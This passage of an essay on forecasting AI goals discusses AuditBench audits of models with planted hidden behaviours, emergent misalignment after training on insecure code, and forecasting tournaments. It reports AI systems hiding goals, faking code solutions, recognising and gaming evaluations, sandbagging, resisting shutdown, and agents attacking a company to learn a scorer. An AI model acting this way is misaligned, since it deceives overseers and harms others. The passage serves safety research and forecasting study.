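Giving the agent these methods was not enough to help. When it had to write its own passages, openings and chats, it succeeded about 35% of the time, about the same as with conversation alone. It never used plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. The second AI system helped by trying many varied inputs that the agent would not have tried on its own.

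Some tools distracted the agent and made it perform worse. Without Petri, the agent discovered in 60 of 64 runs that a model cared strongly about animal welfare. With Petri's reports, it did so in only 37, because it asked fewer questions of its own and followed up whatever the reports mentioned. However, the reports helped it identify models that agreed with users' mistakes, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. Pushing a model's activity towards honesty often made the model confess to faults it did not have, and the agent then looked for those faults.

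*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) argues that an automated auditor's findings can depend on the background information it receives. A failed audit may therefore reflect the auditor as much as the model.

### What the inside of a network adds

Evidence from inside the network might distinguish two goals that would produce the same behaviour, as it could for the poker player who is trying either to win or to lose. AuditBench suggests that this is possible but not yet easy.

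One of the agent's tools breaks the activity in a network into features, many of which correspond to subjects people can recognise. Sheshadri and colleagues used it on a model they had trained to be sceptical of laws regulating AI. Using conversation alone, the agent discovered this scepticism in one run out of 16. With the tool, it found features about regulation and criticism of governments, so it asked the model about specific laws and succeeded in eight runs. When a second AI system wrote either passages or openings for the model, the agent succeeded in 15 runs out of 16 in each case.

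The agent sometimes failed even when it found the right feature. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems it could not solve, the same tool revealed features about the format of programming competitions. These led the agent to ask general questions about puzzles and code, and it never reached the right hypothesis.

The benefit also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Some models were trained on documents describing their planted behaviour and received the weaker training against confessing. For these, tools that examine or alter the network raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. The agent's average success rate was lowest, at 22%, for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training. For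 these, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two points.

### From planted goals to natural ones

These success rates may not apply to goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because brief extra training changes a small part of the network that researchers can interpret fairly easily. A goal that developed gradually throughout training could be spread more widely across the network. But the models with planted behaviours were also trained not to confess them, while an accidental goal might not be concealed this way. Nobody knows which of the 56 models a future system would most resemble, so neither 58% nor 22% is a reliable estimate of the chance of finding its goals.

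Some models used to test auditing methods do not reliably show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a new way of exposing planted behaviour. To qualify, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven qualified. The new method worked on all seven, but it may not work as well on a model that rarely shows its planted behaviour.

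Many of the planted behaviours are habits, and finding a habit is easier than finding the goal behind it. An auditor might discover that a model flatters everyone without learning whether it does so to please them, to earn a high rating or for no further reason. To find out, the auditor would need a situation in which these possibilities lead to different behaviour, such as a user who enjoys flattery but rates it badly.

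Tests of that kind become less informative if a model can recognise them. *Audit tools of the trade* cites work reporting that language models often recognise when researchers are evaluating them. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may be doing so only to pass, like a schemer in training, and repeating the test would not reveal this. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which auditors who could not look inside the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests. This is a strong reason to keep developing tools that examine the network, even though conversation-based tools currently perform better on AuditBench.

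Investigators can also infer a motive from records after the event. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in August 2026, when it concluded that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Such records can include the reasoning a system wrote down while it worked, which is often the most direct evidence of a motive and can distinguish between explanations that fit the actions equally well.

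A system's written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced its behavior. The full title of *Value Leakage* says that a model's own values "silently" shape its answers. For example, a model that stopped early because it disliked the charity receiving the donation might write only that it had done enough. An investigator could test this by changing only the charity and running the task again. If the model then worked for longer, the charity had influenced it, even if its written reasoning never mentioned the charity.

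## Whether some people predict better than others

People who apply the same method to the same mind can reach very different answers, as Kokotajlo and Larsen did about whether Agent-3 would care about reward. If some forecasters were reliably better than others, we could give their answers more weight. The sceptic in the opening argument says we can't identify better forecasters, because nobody learns which guesses about non-human minds were right.

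### What the forecasting tournaments showed

Some people are certainly skilled at forecasting some kinds of questions. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly in geopolitics. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions were resolved in more than a month but less than a year, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

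The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by training people to avoid common errors of judgement. According to *Research Summary*, a post about the project, its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions. Each year the project put its most accurate people into elite teams. Their accuracy stayed high two years in a row, though it should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky.

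Short-term questions let the organisers collect enough forecasts to tell skill from luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 38% chance of getting at least six right, so a score of 60% is little evidence of skill. Over 200 questions, the chance of scoring at least 60% by tossing a coin is about 0.3%. A person who makes one prediction a decade about what superintelligent machines will want can't build up such a record. She also can't learn from her mistakes the way a forecaster can who finds out within months that she was too confident.

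The tournament was about human affairs, and skill at one kind of short-range question may not transfer well even to another. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that AI forecasters do best on questions about how a historical data series will continue, while its own forecasters keep a wide lead on another type of question. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison. But if forecasters rank differently on two kinds of question about the near future, a good record on elections is weak evidence that someone can predict the goals of octopuses or AI systems.

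### People predicting animals and algorithms

A mistaken idea about a mind can lead to worse predictions than random guessing. In *Context and prediction matter for the interpretation of social interactions across species*, people predicted how playful, neutral and aggressive encounters among dogs, monkeys and humans would turn out. They beat chance for nearly every combination of species and encounter type, but did significantly worse than chance for aggressive encounters between dogs.

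*Experience has a limited effect on humans’ ability to predict the outcome* (Donnier, Kovács and colleagues, 2020) found that familiarity did not help much either in predictions about children, dogs and macaques. The Yerkes staff seem to have gained more from experience, but they were predicting the behaviour of particular chimpanzees they had watched for years. Knowing dogs in general may not help much in predicting what two unfamiliar dogs will do.

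*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compares how well people predicted an algorithm's behaviour with how well they identified its objective. People whose idea of the objective fully matched the real one predicted 97.5% of the behaviour correctly, and those with a close match predicted 90%. Identifying the objective was harder than using it to predict. When an algorithm met the study's three criteria for being predictable (available, compact and aligned), 61% of people had a close or complete match, compared with fewer than 1% when it did not.

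Many people in the study also predicted well with a partly or completely wrong idea of the algorithm's objective. This is another case of underdetermination, so an accurate forecaster has not necessarily understood the objective.

Language models are harder to predict because people assume that a model's abilities go together as a person's do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people revise their expectations after seeing a model get something right or wrong. People did so consistently enough for other software to predict their revisions, but the models' actual abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, presumably because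 good answers to some questions had led people to trust them on too many others. The models are now old, and the study concerned what a model can do rather than what it is trying to do.

### A result that researchers did not expect

In late 2024, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a language model can acquire hostile attitudes from training that never mentions them. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They wanted to know whether the model could describe its new behavior. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) that it could, and that it also rated itself poorly aligned with human interests. Betley wondered whether that rating was accurate, so he asked the model questions unrelated to code.

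The model sometimes named leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and sometimes suggested something dangerous when a user complained of boredom. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Evans gave Filan approximate rates for this behavior.

| Model and questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before the extra training | Almost none in thousands |
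| After training on insecure code, on questions fixed in advance | 6% |
| After training on insecure code, on eight questions that brought out the behaviour | 20% |
| After training on secure code | At most 1% or 2% |

The 6% figure is the better target for a forecaster, since the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing some of the answers. The comparison with secure code shows that the misalignment depended on the flaws in the code, not just on training with code. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the misalignment mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class.

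Before publishing, the group surveyed AI researchers, including safety specialists, without telling them there was a surprising result. The researchers did not expect the result, and Evans knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. He describes the survey as a "little survey", so it is better evidence that the result surprised the field than that nobody could have foreseen it.

Explanations followed quickly. Evans suggests that training made the assistant's whole character more malicious, because a malicious character would be more likely to write such code. A character who is kind and honest except when writing Python would be very strange, and the training text would have contained few like it. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation with their persona selection model, but they published it in 2026, after this result, so it can only be credited with predicting later ones.

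Later results fit the explanation only partly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time after narrow training in medicine, finance or sport. But *Position* (2026) describes models trained on one of two harmless datasets, the first expressing unusual aesthetic preferences and the second a taste for toilet humour and the like. Respectively, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers were misaligned, about as many as another group had found after training on deliberately bad code. If training on odd tastes can have this effect, malice in the training examples can't be the whole cause.

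Experts who accept the result still disagree about what it implies. Filan mentions that Yudkowsky considered it very good news, because it suggests that models learn a general direction from good to evil and that developers could push them toward good. Evans was less reassured, since models capable of this had been available for some time and nobody had noticed. Anthropic was later surprised too. It had trained some models for internal use to help with any request, however harmful, and Evans says they had some malicious tendencies of their own that the company had not intended.

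Such cases don't show that experts usually fail. Researchers are much more likely to publish and discuss a surprising result than an expected one, and few would survey their colleagues about training that everyone correctly thought harmless. A fair test needs a large set of questions that includes the cases where nothing went wrong.

### Can AI systems forecast one another?

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 5,000 questions for AI systems to forecast. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception. The forecaster estimates how likely the training is to increase that misbehaviour by more than harmless training would. To find the answers, Chen and colleagues trained 17 models on 32 sets of examples and gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions for every kind of misbehaviour.

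The forecasters were tested on the five most capable of the 17 models, using training examples that were also new. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases. On a version of the test in which it increased in half the cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, so both were about as accurate as tossing a coin.

A more structured method worked better. One AI system read samples of the training examples and reported anything corrupting in them, and another rated the report. A simple statistical formula then combined four numbers: how often that misbehaviour had increased in earlier training runs, how strongly the examples encouraged it, how strongly they encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model misbehaved before training. The ranking score below is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability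 to a case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not.

| Forecaster | Ranking score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Says 22% every time | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| An open model trained on earlier results | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The formula, given the four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 |

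The 22% row is a baseline that comes from the share of cases in which misbehaviour increased, though a forecaster wouldn't have known that share exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its Brier score was worse than the baseline's. The open model scored only slightly better than the baseline, while the formula scored clearly better because the weight it gave each number had been set using earlier training runs.

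The formula used two ratings of the training examples but relied almost entirely on the one for misbehaviour of any kind. Forecasters can therefore now use the advice that follows from the discovery of emergent misalignment, which is to look for a general push towards bad behaviour as well as examples of the particular behaviour they fear. Nobody has shown that the method works as well outside multiple-choice tests. When Chen and colleagues used it to remove suspect examples from real training data, the models usually gave fewer bad answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

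AI systems do better at predicting performance than misalignment. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much 269 changes to machine-learning programs would raise or lower the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half the variation in the results. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so we can't compare their figures directly. Still, a general inability to reason about training probably doesn't explain the poor forecasts of misalignment.

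A model might have an advantage in predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 versions of language models on nine kinds of behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They compared several ways of predicting the situations in which a model would misbehave most. A correlation of 1 means the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they didn't track them at all.

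| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

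The most accurate predictor did not consult the model. The models seem able to predict roughly how AI assistants behave, but little about how their own behaviour differs from that of other assistants. They also predicted less harmful behaviour when a question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general.

The simple baseline in the last row works less well when models differ from one another, which limits its use for predicting goals. It correlated at 0.83 with which subjects were hard for a model, because the same subjects are hard for most models. On one of the two tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, it correlated at −0.09, because models differed much more in where they went wrong. But abilities are not always easier to predict than tendencies, since the baseline's highest correlation, 0.89, was with when models would exploit flaws in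 how a task was scored.

A forecaster can also try to work out what a model believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that more capable models act more consistently on their estimates of how likely things are, so an observer can infer an estimate from one kind of decision and use it to predict a different kind. In some of these tests, the prompt stated the betting odds or the threshold for acting. Those tests involve only the easier half of Dennett's method, since the observer already knows what the model is supposed to want and has to work out only what it believes.

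### Grading older predictions about AI goals

There is very little evidence about predicting goals, as distinct from abilities and habits. Three of the four teams that audited a model with a hidden objective found it, but they could question the model first, so they were investigating rather than forecasting. Alexander described the naked mole-rat's way of life in advance, but there were no competing predictions to compare with his. For AI systems, the best remaining evidence is what people wrote years before capable systems existed.

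In a 2008 paper, Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to do things like protect themselves, but he gave no date or probability. The prediction is also hard to refute, because if a system doesn't try to protect itself, a defender can say that it isn't advanced enough or that its developers counteracted the tendency.

Since then, some AI systems have interfered with attempts to switch them off. This is the kind of behaviour Omohundro warned of in 2008, and it would have surprised anyone who thought software never resists its users. But it counts as a success for him only if today's language models are advanced enough for his argument to apply, and if they interfered because staying on would serve their goals. He said neither in 2008, and researchers dispute the second.

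Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model could resist shutdown because it picked up the idea from that writing, much as Claude Opus 4 probably picked up its talk of paperclips. Omohundro would then have predicted the behaviour correctly but misidentified its cause, and his own paper might have contributed to the behaviour.

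The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, made claims about human values that people still argue over. In his 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked whether GPT-4 should have changed their minds, since it followed human directions and kept within moral limits fairly well. Many readers thought Barnett was accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would never understand human values, so he added a note at the top saying he was not.

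MIRI's researchers had often cited the complexity of human values as a reason to expect that aligning AI would be hard. Barnett took them to mean that it would be hard to get a system that could usefully tell people how good an outcome is. On this reading, a system that merely understood human values would not be enough, because it might lie about them or stay silent. He thought GPT-4 came close to judging outcomes for people about as well as an average person could.

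A MIRI researcher replied that GPT-4's answers to ethical questions would matter only if he had once argued that getting an AI system to understand ethics was a hard part of the problem, and neither he nor Barnett believed he had. Another reply was that a rough grasp of human values is good enough for a chatbot but not for a far more powerful system, which would pursue any error in its goal much further. One participant conceded that he had changed his mind. He wrote that in 2007 people thought only a superintelligence could put human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill us before this helped, but by 2023 a language model could supply an approximation.

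| Possible prediction | Did MIRI make it in advance? | What GPT-4 showed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will not understand human values | No, as both sides agree | It would have been wrong |
| People will struggle to get a usable account of human values from an AI system that isn't dangerous | Disputed | It looks wrong, at least for ordinary situations |
| A superintelligence will understand human values but not adopt them | Yes | Very little, because GPT-4 was not a superintelligence |

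Barnett has a fair case on the middle row. An argument for pessimism based on the complexity of values should weaken somewhat when a machine handles that complexity well. But he had to reconstruct the prediction from old essays, and the people he attributes it to deny having made it, so we can't score it like a forecast in Tetlock's tournament. The bottom row, which is the one about goals, remains untested.

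### Why sceptics and pessimists did not converge

People might still agree about an untested question if they heard one another's best arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament that revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute brought some of them together to find out why they disagreed about AI.

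The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two groups. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, who were mostly forecasters with excellent records on short-range questions, gave 0.12%. After weeks of reading and discussing each other's arguments, neither group had moved much towards the other's view.

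The disagreement therefore came more from the groups' different general views of how the world changes, and of who had to prove their case, than from ignorance of the other side's arguments. Someone who thinks humanity rarely faces sudden ruin will want strong evidence before giving it more than a tiny probability, while someone who thinks minds more capable than ours are dangerous by default will want evidence that they are safe. An argument about what a superintelligence would want can therefore fail to change either person's mind.

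The groups were much closer about the long run. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm could happen.

These forecasts are only indirectly about goals, because a catastrophe also depends on what AI systems can do and how well people control them. Two forecasters could agree completely about a system's goals and still disagree about the danger. The sceptics' good records don't settle who is right, because they earned them on questions that were answered within a year.

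The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the best of these to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. To raise their estimate from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not.
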